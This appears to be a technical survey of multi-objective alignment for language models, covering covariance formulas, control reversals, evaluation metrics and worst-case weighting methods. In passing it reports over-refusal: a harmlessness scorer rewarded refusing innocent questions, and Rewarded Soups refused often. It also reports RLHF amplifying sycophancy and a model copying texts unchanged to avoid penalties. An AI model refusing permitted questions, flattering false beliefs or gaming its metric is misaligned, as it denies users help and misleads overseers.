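*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a formula for two answers that explains the pattern. If the model writes one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the covariance of two scores is p(1 − p) times the gap between the answers on the first score times the gap on the second. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4 when both answers are equally likely and is near zero when the model nearly always writes the same one. The model is therefore most sensitive to changes in the weights when it is split between two answers with very different scores.

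### Side effects

The derivation doesn't depend on the weight on reward j, so it also applies to qualities with no weight. If helpful answers tend to be longer, raising the weight on helpfulness makes answers longer even when length isn't one of the objectives.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to agreement with a user's false beliefs. For the ideal model, training increases this agreement on a prompt exactly when agreement and e^(R/β) have a positive covariance across the reference model's answers. When the penalty is strong, agreement increases if agreeing answers get a higher reward on average. When it is weak, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest and even reverse the direction of the effect. A small test of new weights may therefore fail to predict the effect of a large change.

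Side effects can also occur without a KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar formula for generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Let U be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in any quality's average is then N times the covariance of that quality with U^(N−1). Directional Preference Alignment keeps the best of 16 answers, so the exponent is 15. U^15 is about 0.46 for an answer at the 95th percentile and about 0.00003 for one in the middle. The side effects therefore come from the other qualities that the top few answers share.

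### When two rewards are nearly the same

If the developer has rescaled two rewards to have a standard deviation of 1, their covariance equals their correlation, ρ. Moving ε of the weight from the second reward to the first then raises the first by ε(1 − ρ)/β. When ρ is close to 1, changing the weights this way therefore has little effect.

*HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness in its dataset's human ratings, up from 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer data. Moving weight from correctness to helpfulness would therefore have less than 6% of the effect it would have if the two were uncorrelated, so a slider between them would do almost nothing. The 6% figure is only a rough guide, because these correlations are for ratings across many prompts, whereas the derivation uses the covariance across answers to a single prompt.

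In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) "whiten" correlated rewards, replacing them with combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal spreads. They trained LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, with equal weights on the whitened rewards. When two original rewards have equal spreads, weighting their whitened versions equally gives the same ranking as adding the originals.

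Letting users weight the whitened rewards would be risky. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so whitened helpfulness is 2.45 times helpfulness minus 1.74 times correctness. Moving the slider would now have an effect, but a user who put all the weight on helpfulness would be rewarding answers that seem helpful but are wrong.

Rewards that conflict have the opposite problem, because the weights have a strong effect but raising one reward lowers the other. With a correlation of −0.5, moving ε of the weight raises the first reward by 1.5ε/β and lowers the second by the same amount. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the more helpful answer is the less harmless one in a substantial share of the answer pairs in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dialogue dataset. It removes the pairs with the most conflict before training a specialist for each objective, so that averaging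 the specialists works better. This suits a developer who wants one balanced model, but it has a drawback for user control, since the discarded pairs are the ones that best teach the specialists to differ.

### When the reward moves the wrong way

Suppose the first of two rewards has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 3, with a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 3 = 2.4. When a user moves ε of the weight from the second reward to the first,

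- the first changes by ε(1 − 2.4)/β = −1.4ε/β, and
- the second changes by ε(2.4 − 9)/β = −6.6ε/β.

The user asked for more of the first reward and got less of both.

Moving weight from the second reward to the first can lower the first reward. This happens when the second reward varies more, and so influences the model more, and raising it also raises the first. Reducing the second reward's weight then lowers the first reward by more than the first reward's extra weight raises it. The new model can be worse on both rewards and still be optimal because it is closer to the reference model, which makes its penalty smaller.

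If the rewards follow a joint normal distribution across the reference model's answers, the covariances are the same at every choice of weights, and the effect persists across the whole range. The table shows the gains over the reference model when β is 1. The last two columns show these gains, measured in standard deviations, after the developer rescales both rewards to have equal spreads.

| Weights on first / second | First, raw | Second, raw | First, equal spreads | Second, equal spreads |
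|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | +2.4 | +9.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | +1.7 | +5.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 1 / 0 | +1.0 | +2.4 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

With raw scores, the first reward is highest when it has no weight. Raising its weight lowers it whenever the correlation between the two rewards is greater than the first reward's standard deviation divided by the second's, which is 1/3 here. With equal standard deviations, that ratio is 1, which a correlation can't exceed, so the reversal disappears. Moving ε of the weight to the first reward then raises it by 0.2ε/β.

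Equal spreads therefore keep the control moving the answer in the right direction, as well as affecting the effective weight. Bai and colleagues measure how closely a plain sum of rewards matches equal influence by the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. This is 0.8 for standard deviations of 1 and 3, and 1 after normalisation. Even the mismatch at 0.8 is enough to reverse the control in this example.

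Even in the raw case, the first reward does better relative to the second. This doesn't depend on the covariance formula. The old model is at least as good as the new one at the old weights, and the new model is at least as good as the old one at the new weights. Adding those two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

ε × (change in first reward − change in second reward) ≥ 0.

A reversal therefore needs a penalty or something else that keeps the model from maximizing the weighted sum. Without one, a fall in the first reward would mean that both rewards fell, and the old model would still have the higher weighted sum.

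### Why a designer may want a negative weight

Length is the standard example of a side effect that non-negative weights can't remove, and Wang and colleagues gave verbosity only zero or negative weights in training.

The same formulas give the size of the correction. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and each has a standard deviation of 1. With a weight of h on helpfulness and v on verbosity, average verbosity changes by (ρh + v)/β compared with the reference model. It stays the same only if v = −ρh. If v is 0, average verbosity still rises by ρh/β.

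In the HelpSteer ratings, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is 0.256, so the neutral direction is about 14 degrees below the helpfulness axis. Choosing it reduces the gain in helpfulness by ρ², or 6.5%. In HelpSteer2, the correlation is 0.06 and the neutral angle is about 3 degrees. A negative verbosity weight that cancels padding in one dataset could therefore make answers too short in another.

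A designer can get the same effect as a negative weight on verbosity by defining the objective as brevity and giving it a positive weight, or by correcting the rewards before users see them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model with 19 objectives and found that most correlated strongly with verbosity. Any non-negative weights would keep that bias, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each reward, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. Users then never handle a negative weight, but the correction is right only on average and will be too large on prompts that need a long answer.

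Shapira and colleagues propose a similar remedy for agreement with false beliefs: subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, this produces the one closest to the ordinary trained model. The penalty is in effect a negative weight on agreement, only as large as needed to keep the model from agreeing more often than the reference model.

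### What may fail in a trained network

The covariance formula and the size of the neutral negative weight both assume that the model reaches its exact optimum on every prompt and for every choice of weights. The inequality between the two rewards holds for any network and any penalty, provided training finds the best model available for each choice of weights. If a test shows the first reward falling relative to the second by more than noise can explain, training did not find the best available model for at least one choice of weights.

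A single model that serves all users may respond less to the weights than the formula predicts. Lee and colleagues point out that some of its behaviour will be the same whatever the weights, and that this shared part is trained on each objective only at its average weight. If two objectives each have an average weight of 0.5, the shared part moves half as far for each reward as a specialist trained with the same β. Two methods with the same stated penalty can therefore move different distances from the reference model.

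Lu and Jiang tested a version of the covariance rule that predicts how a reward changes over the next small step of training at fixed weights. The reward should rise if its covariance with the weighted sum is positive and fall if it is negative. On an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the reward for obeying the user's constraints rose by 0.19.

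On maths problems, the rule failed to predict a large drop in accuracy. The covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 as training continued. Training on accuracy alone ended at about 0.54, so most of the drop came from combining the objectives. On news summaries, coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, even though covariances were negative on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the rule describing only one update, while the covariances change as the model does.

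The effect of changing the weights depends on the network too. With the same training procedure, most of the weighting methods tested reduced accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B but improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together on Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size. A developer can estimate the covariances from a batch of sampled answers to see which side effects to expect, but has to train the model to find out how large those effects are.

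## Do models follow the weights in tests?

The formulas in the previous section describe an ideal model, so developers have to test how a trained one responds. Typically they run the model on the same prompts at several settings of the weights and plot the average of each reward at each setting. Many papers then report how good the set of points is as a whole, without checking whether each setting produced the trade-off it was meant to produce.

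### What the measures can hide

Suppose three models each explain inflation at helpfulness weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first follows the weights, writing a full page at 0.8, a paragraph at 0.5 and a single line at 0.2. The second ignores them and writes nearly the same paragraph each time. The third reverses them, writing a single line at 0.8 and a full page at 0.2.

| Measure | Follows the weights | Ignores them | Reverses them |
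|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 55 | 42 | 55 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 22.5 | near 0 | 22.5 |
| Expected utility | 7.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | +1 | none | −1 |

- **Hypervolume** is the covered area that earlier sections used to compare fronts, measured here from (0, 0). It depends on where the points are, not on which weights produced them.
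- **Sparsity** is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring points. Small gaps should mean that users can choose finely, but a model that never changes its answer has the smallest gaps of all.
- **Expected utility** finds the best weighted sum that any of the points offers for each choice of weights, then averages these. It assumes that the user always gets the best point.
- **Cosine similarity** compares the direction of the rewards with the direction of the weights. A balanced answer is never far from any of the three directions, so the model that ignores the weights still gets 0.90.
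- **Rank correlation** puts the settings in order of an objective's weight, then in order of its reward, and compares the two orders.

This also happens with real agents. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trained to play three video games, some of which took the weights as input and some of which never saw them. In a battle-arena game, an agent that never saw the weights played better, so its hypervolume was 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the agent that did see them.

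The rank correlations between weight and reward were more informative. In Tetris, they were between 0.70 and 0.87 for the three rewards. In Snake, they were 0.96, −0.16 and −0.66, so raising the weight on the third reward tended to lower it. The average of the three Snake correlations, about 0.05, would have hidden both the good control of the first reward and the reversal of the third.

Rank correlation does not measure how much a score changes. If helpfulness rises from 7.00 to 7.01 to 7.02 as its weight increases, the correlation is a perfect +1, but no user would notice the difference. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) tests sliders for text attributes by fitting a line to a judge's scores at seven slider levels, and the slope of that line does measure the size of the change.

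### Tests with numerical weights

The best result for a language model comes from He and colleagues, whose Multi-Objective Control penalises a mismatch between rewards and weights. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Their model ordered all 55 pairs of the eleven settings correctly, both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. It also handled weights it had not seen in training.

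Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 on humour and helpfulness because six of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order. Rewarded Soups scored a perfect 1.00 on the same task but had the smallest hypervolume, 6.1, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context and 14.2 for Multi-Objective Control. A method can therefore follow the weights and still give worse answers than the other methods at every setting.

The perfect tau is a little less impressive than it sounds, because He et al. ordered the settings by the angle of the average reward vector, not by each reward separately. If more weight on humour lowered both rewards but lowered helpfulness more, the angle would still turn towards humour. Reward models also supplied all the scores, and the researchers acknowledge that human ratings would be stronger evidence.

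*Swiss-Knife* is the opposite case. Karmakar and colleagues ran it at seven weight settings on 120 prompts, and another language model graded the answers. Of the six methods they compared, it had the largest hypervolume (0.580, with Rewarded Soups next at 0.506) and the most evenly spaced points. It also had the best balanced score at every setting. But the grades hardly followed the weights:

| Weights on helpfulness / honesty / harmlessness | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
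|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.799 | 0.651 | 0.955 |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.787 | 0.649 | 0.965 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.799 | 0.680 | 0.973 |
| ½ / ½ / 0 | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.962 |
| ½ / 0 / ½ | 0.787 | 0.694 | 0.968 |
| 0 / ½ / ½ | 0.807 | 0.694 | 0.965 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.960 |

Honesty got its lowest grade when it had all the weight, and one of its two highest grades came at a setting where it had none. Across all three objectives, the rank correlation between requested weight and achieved grade was +0.21, which is not statistically significant. Without normalisation, the correlation was −0.01.

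The correlation between weight and grade also differs by objective, which the pooled figure doesn't show. Calculated from the grades in the table, it is about +0.75 for harmlessness, +0.05 for helpfulness and −0.10 for honesty. Harmlessness may therefore respond to its weight, but with seven settings even +0.75 could be chance, and the harmlessness grades span only 0.018.

Karmakar and colleagues note that the even spacing partly reflects a narrow span, and that the balanced score varied no more between settings (0.028) than it did for the unsteered model (0.030), which never receives the weights. The high sampling temperature discussed in the previous section probably contributes.

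Rewarded Soups varied far more, by 0.220. With all the weight on harmlessness, its harmlessness grade rose to 0.998, but its helpfulness grade fell to 0.408 because it refused so often. Karmakar and colleagues count this as a collapse, and for most users it would be. But a user who puts no weight on helpfulness has asked for this, and refusing is the easiest way to be harmless. Rewarded Soups therefore arguably followed the weights better here than *Swiss-Knife* did. A developer who doesn't want such answers should prevent users from putting all or nearly all the weight on harmlessness, rather than prefer a method whose weights have little effect.

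### Asking in words

Most people describe the changes they want in words, such as "make this a bit more formal". *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models carry out such requests when rewriting a text. The study used no preference weights, and the models had no special training to follow any, but it is useful here because it separates two kinds of error that a single score combines.

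They describe every text by four numbers: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Fixed formulas calculate these, so no judge is involved, and each runs from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the user's goal and ẑ the model's rewrite, all as points in this space. The requested change is d = z* − z₀, the actual change is m = ẑ − z₀, and the remaining error is e = z* − ẑ. Then

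steering error = ‖e‖

miscalibration = |e · d| / ‖d‖²

side effects = ‖e − (e · d / ‖d‖²)d‖ / ‖m‖.

Miscalibration is how far the rewrite undershoots or overshoots the goal along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Chang and colleagues measure side effects with orthogonality, which is the part of the change perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the whole change.

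Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality, which gives a steering error of 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the rewrite covers three-quarters of the requested change in difficulty. The side-effect measure is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, because formality changed more than difficulty did.

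The test used 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, with 32 goals for each, 2,048 in total. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leave the fourth unchanged. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly so that rare combinations, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as common ones. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The scoring used the same bands, so a model didn't lose points just because the words were vague.

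Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452. A perfect model would score 0, and picking random levels for each attribute would give 0.770. Its side effects, measured as the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, were 0.718, the best of the Llama models. That is an angle of about 46 degrees from the requested direction, if the text moved towards the goal rather than away from it. Larger models had less miscalibration (0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 0.667 for the 8-billion one), but side effects barely improved. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar trends.

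Some of these side effects have the same pattern as the correlated rewards in the previous section. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its error was 0.404 when the request moved both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The formulas allow either combination, so the model was probably reproducing the way the two attributes usually occur together in ordinary writing.

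### Attempts to reduce the errors

Better prompts helped only with miscalibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific instructions and dropping the request to change nothing else cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe.

Repeated sampling worked better. Choosing the best of four rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B gave a median error of 0.404, lower than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.429). The small model can therefore write suitable texts but rarely does. However, each doubling of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, and picking the best rewrite requires knowing the user's goal as exact numbers.

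Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This task was easier because it involved only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and requests to change one of them. The figures are means, so they can't be compared with the medians above.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
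| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Side effects rose slightly after training, but the starting figure was artificially low because the model had copied the text unchanged for 13% of the requests. Copying causes no side effects but does nothing for the user, and the model stopped doing it after training. Penalising only side effects cut them to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, so a developer has to train against both errors together.

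Training also shrank the gap in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The researchers' conclusion that training disentangled the two attributes is therefore generous.

### Newer models and other controls

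The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. *GenCtrl* (2026) used numbers instead of words, asking small models to write stories with a formality between 0 and 1. They often overshot badly, even when told how formal their last attempt had been. Larger models did better, though the gains levelled off at about 4 billion parameters. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, kept strong and weak instructions in the right order but blurred finer distinctions between words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control gets worse as requests become more specific.

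None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Their miscalibration is probably lower, since it tended to fall as model size increased. Side effects are harder to predict, because they hardly improved between the small and large models that Chang and colleagues tested.

Controlling several qualities at once may also be harder than it appears in the usual tests, which use two objectives. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, studied a different kind of control, which adds a vector for each trait to a model's internal activations. Combining two traits lowered their average strength by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. With four traits, most methods no longer made the model express them at all.

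The comparison is limited because these vectors don't maximise a weighted sum. The covariance formula implies that an ideal model's side effects are symmetric, meaning that weight i affects reward j exactly as much as weight j affects reward i. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that side effects between 67 behaviours were often asymmetric. Strengthening one behaviour could boost another, while strengthening the second suppressed the first.

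### Can the scorers tell the objectives apart?

Most of these tests of language models rely on reward models or AI judges, with Chang and colleagues' formulas an exception. A model can learn to score well on the particular reward models used to train it, so Lee and colleagues also scored theirs with reward models that were not used in its training. *Swiss-Knife* used a separate judge, but it was a Qwen model grading answers from another Qwen model.

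Judges are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied. A small effect of the weights could easily go undetected in such scores.

Another risk is a halo effect, where a good general impression raises every grade and makes separate objectives seem to move together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this on two sets of essays and found that no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters. Some halo effect remained in both the AI and human grades.

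Reward models may separate objectives even less clearly than the human ratings they learn from. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) examined ArmoRM, the 19-objective reward model from the previous section. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.85 in the ratings but about 0.98 in ArmoRM's scores for a language model's answers. By the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.98 means that moving weight between the two would have about 2% of the effect it would have if they were uncorrelated. A test scored by ArmoRM could therefore hardly distinguish an answer that had become more helpful from one that had become more correct.

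In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test whether reward models internally separate six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they freeze the reward model, take the internal representation it uses to calculate its score, and train a simple classifier to predict human labels from that representation. The easy version has two labels per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

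No reward model ranked high on all six. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average on the easy version (79.6%), scoring 90.9% on harmlessness but only 71.1% on helpfulness. On the hard version, it averaged 67.0% and identified the right level of correctness only 51.5% of the time. RM-Gemma-2B matched or beat it on helpfulness and correctness in the easy version but scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, little better than chance.

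Some of the high scores may mean little. Five of the sixteen models in the main comparison scored exactly 90.9% on easy complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave nearly every answer the most common label. A good score shows that the reward model contains the information, but not that the reward depends on it. But in a follow-up with ten reward models, the ones that scored higher on a quality in MRMBench also tended to produce language models that did better on it, with correlations above 0.8 for each quality.

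Training a separate reward model for each objective may help. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on just one. They attributed part of this to neurons that are used for both objectives and push the score in conflicting directions.

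## How well is the worst-served choice of weights treated?

A model can score well on average across many choices of weights and still do badly for the users who picked some of them. Several methods therefore train or steer the model to do as well as possible on the weights it handles worst, as if an adversary had chosen them.

This adversary is a mathematical procedure for finding weights that give a low weighted sum, and it is meant to help users. A person who wants harmful answers would do better with weights at which the model already scores well, such as 100% on helpfulness and 0% on harmlessness. A model can therefore improve greatly at its worst weights without becoming safer.

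### Why random weights leave gaps

A preference-conditioned model is usually trained on randomly drawn weights to maximise the average weighted sum. Lee and colleagues show how this can leave a minority of users worse off. Suppose 10% of the draws fall in a region where the objectives are hard to reconcile. One model scores 7 at the common weights and 5 at the hard ones, and another scores 8 and 4. Training favours the second because its average is higher, 7.6 against 6.8, even though it scores lower for the users who are worst served under both models.

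Drawing the hard weights more often would help, but developers don't know in advance which weights are hard. They usually draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1 and has one parameter, α, for each objective. With two objectives and parameters of (1, 1), all weights are equally likely. Parameters of (5, 5) put 96% of the draws between 0.2 and 0.8, while (0.5, 0.5) gives one objective or the other more than 90% of the weight in 41% of draws.

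Lee and colleagues trained models with each of these three settings on the Anthropic-HH dialogues. The centre-heavy setting, (5, 5), was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Drawing more weights near the extremes recovered the front. The hard region can also move as the model improves, so a setting that suits the objectives at the start may not suit them later.

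### How MAESTRO finds the hard weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the Dirichlet parameters during training. Its goal is

max over models of [min over α of the average weighted sum, with weights drawn from Dirichlet(α)].

Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Draw eight prompts, each with weights from the current distribution, and have the model answer them.
2. Change the parameters so that weights whose answers scored badly become more likely.
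3. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and train the model on the answers with PPO, using the ordinary weighted sum as the reward.

For the second step, let R be an answer's score and R̄ the average score of the eight answers. For each objective i, the method calculates

gᵢ = average of (R − R̄) × (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]),

where E[log wᵢ] is the average of log wᵢ under the current distribution. It then multiplies αᵢ by e^(−ηgᵢ), where η is a step size, set to 0.1 for two objectives.

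Training starts with both parameters at 1, where E[log wᵢ] is −1. At equal weights, log wᵢ is about −0.69 for both objectives, which is above that average. If answers at equal weights score badly, both values of g are negative, so both parameters rise and the next weights drawn tend to be closer to equal. If answers with 90% of the weight on humour score badly, the humour parameter rises and the helpfulness parameter falls.

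The adversary could instead pick the single worst list of weights each time. Training would then improve the model only for those weights, and would shift abruptly whenever the worst list changed. Lee and colleagues keep some spread in the weights by capping each parameter of the adversary's distribution at 100. With both parameters at the cap, the weights still have a standard deviation of about 0.035.

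They also guard against mismatched scales by making R in the formula a weighted sum of approximate ranks, computed by comparing each answer's rewards with those of the other seven. As they acknowledge, this makes the update a heuristic rather than the exact gradient of the stated goal.

A low weighted sum doesn't always mean that the model serves those weights badly. In the inflation example, a perfect model scores 9 with all the weight on either objective but only 6.5 at equal weights, because the objectives conflict. The adversary would keep shifting training towards equal weights even if the model could not improve there. Lee and colleagues did find much lower weighted sums near equal weights than at the extremes. A better target would be the shortfall from the best possible score at each choice of weights, but finding that score takes a separate training run for each choice.

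### Does it help the worst-served users?

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on LLaMA-2-7B with 11 choices of weights. The table shows the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Lowest weighted sum | Highest minus lowest | Average weighted sum | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 2.032 | 0.976 | 18.53 |
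| Bone Soup | 0.407 | 2.003 | 1.124 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 2.162 | 0.828 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.245 | 0.766 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.320 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO had the best result at its worst weights and also the best average, so the gain did not make results worse for other users. The gap between the highest and lowest results is less informative alone, since a model that ignores the weights can also have a small gap. Training a separate model for each of the 11 choices took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 each, while MAESTRO covered all 11 in roughly the GPU time needed to train one of those models.

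The lowest weighted sum is a flawed measure because it depends on the arbitrary zero points of the rewards. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score would make the settings that weight helpfulness heavily look well served, and could change which method has the best worst case. Subtracting the best possible score at each setting would cancel such constants.

MAESTRO also did better than Bone Soup when trading off humour and helpfulness, with a lowest score of 1.084 against 0.665. On a summarisation task, Bone Soup did better at its worst weights than MAESTRO did at its own. The two reward models in that task, one for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the original post, ranked pairs of summaries the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With so little conflict between them, the weights hardly matter, and an adversary can find almost no weights that do much worse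 than the rest.

The table doesn't show how much of MAESTRO's lead comes from the adversary, because the methods differ in many other ways. The comparison with the three fixed distributions is more informative. The adversary improved modestly on the best fixed setting for harmlessness against helpfulness, and much more for humour against helpfulness. Most of MAESTRO's lead may therefore come from the rest of its training.

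When Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that the method had overfitted to the original scorers. The test also showed that, on Anthropic-HH, the original harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals even of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the new scorer penalised those refusals. This fault affected every method.

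MAESTRO's lead was widest on BeaverTails, where prompts are longer than in Anthropic-HH. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rest of a prompt can weaken the effect of the weights at its start, and that their training keeps the weights effective. This explanation is plausible and would also matter for adversarial text, but the two datasets differ in more than prompt length.

### Choosing the worst weights while writing

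Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) moves the game from training to the moment of writing. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, first train a value function for each objective, which looks at an unfinished answer and predicts the reward the finished one will get. At each step the system considers possible continuations z, with predicted rewards Vᵢ(z), and solves

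max over p of min over w of [λ × (average of Σ wᵢVᵢ(z) under p) − KL(p ‖ p_ref)].

Here p is a probability distribution over continuations, and λ does the job of 1/β in the earlier formulas. For any fixed weights, the best p is proportional to p_ref(z) × e^(λΣwᵢVᵢ(z)), as before. Substituting this back leaves only the logarithm of the normalising constant, so the worst weights are the ones that minimise

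log Σ p_ref(z) × e^(λΣwᵢVᵢ(z)).

This is a convex problem with one unknown per objective, so it is quick to solve. In practice, the system samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, estimates the worst weights from them, and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted sum. A large λ puts most of the weight on the objective that is doing worst, while a small λ keeps the weights nearly equal.

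Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with GPT-4o grading helpfulness and harmlessness separately. An answer won if its lower grade beat the lower grade of the unmodified model's answer. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights, a lead small enough to be chance. RMOD took 3.28 seconds to write 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for equal weights and 0.32 for the unmodified model, so nearly all the extra time comes from generating and scoring candidates. In a test with five objectives, equal weights raised the other scores but lowered safety, while RMOD improved safety.

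The last step still uses a weighted sum, so it has the same problem with dents in the front. Among the three answers about medicines, the worst-served choice is equal weights, and the system would pick either the full answer or the refusal, each of which scores 0 on one objective. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score would give the careful answer.

### Letting the weights shift without losing the user's choice

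RMOD takes no weights from the user. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, start from the user's weights and let them shift as the answer develops. Their method needs no reward models. For each objective, it compares the probability of each token with and without an instruction asking for that quality, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Let Sᵢ be the total for objective i over the answer so far, and w₀ the user's weights. The new weights minimise

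Σ wᵢSᵢ + τ × KL(w ‖ w₀).

The first term moves weight towards neglected objectives, and the second charges for moving away from the user's choice. The solution is

wᵢ = w₀ᵢ × e^(−Sᵢ/τ) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose a user picks 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity, and τ is 1, the value in the main experiments. If helpfulness gets ahead by 1 point, the weights become about 0.60 and 0.40. If it gets ahead by 2 points, they become 0.35 and 0.65. With τ at 10, a lead of 1 point changes them only to 0.78 and 0.22.

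Luo and colleagues tested the method on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences, such as a style or level of expertise. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of the four grades averaged 3.22, compared with 2.96 when the prompt listed the preferences and 3.10 for the best competing method. Shifting the weights seems to account for only a little of this improvement. In a separate test on a much smaller model, turning off the weight shifting reduced the lowest grade from 1.87 to 1.80.

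### Do these methods override the user?

MAESTRO uses its adversary only during training, so the finished model receives the user's weights unchanged. This largely answers the objection that someone who asks for 80% helpfulness should get it, however badly another choice of weights would be served. Users could still lose out if training neglected their weights in favour of harder ones, but in the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO beat the best fixed distribution all along the front.

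The objection succeeds completely against RMOD, which treats a person who wants a full page about inflation the same as a person who wants one line. If both receive the paragraph, the first person, whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2, loses 0.8 points compared with the full page. Son and colleagues designed the method for cases where nobody knows the right weights, and it is a reasonable default there, but it makes little sense once a user has stated a choice.

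MATO falls somewhere in between, but there is little evidence on it. The test with four preferences used equal weights, so it doesn't show how well MATO handles a lopsided choice. In another test, Luo and colleagues varied the weights on humour and helpfulness in steps of 0.2, and MATO produced a better Pareto front than other training-free methods. They did not repeat that test with each choice of weights held fixed, which would have shown how much control is lost when MATO shifts them.

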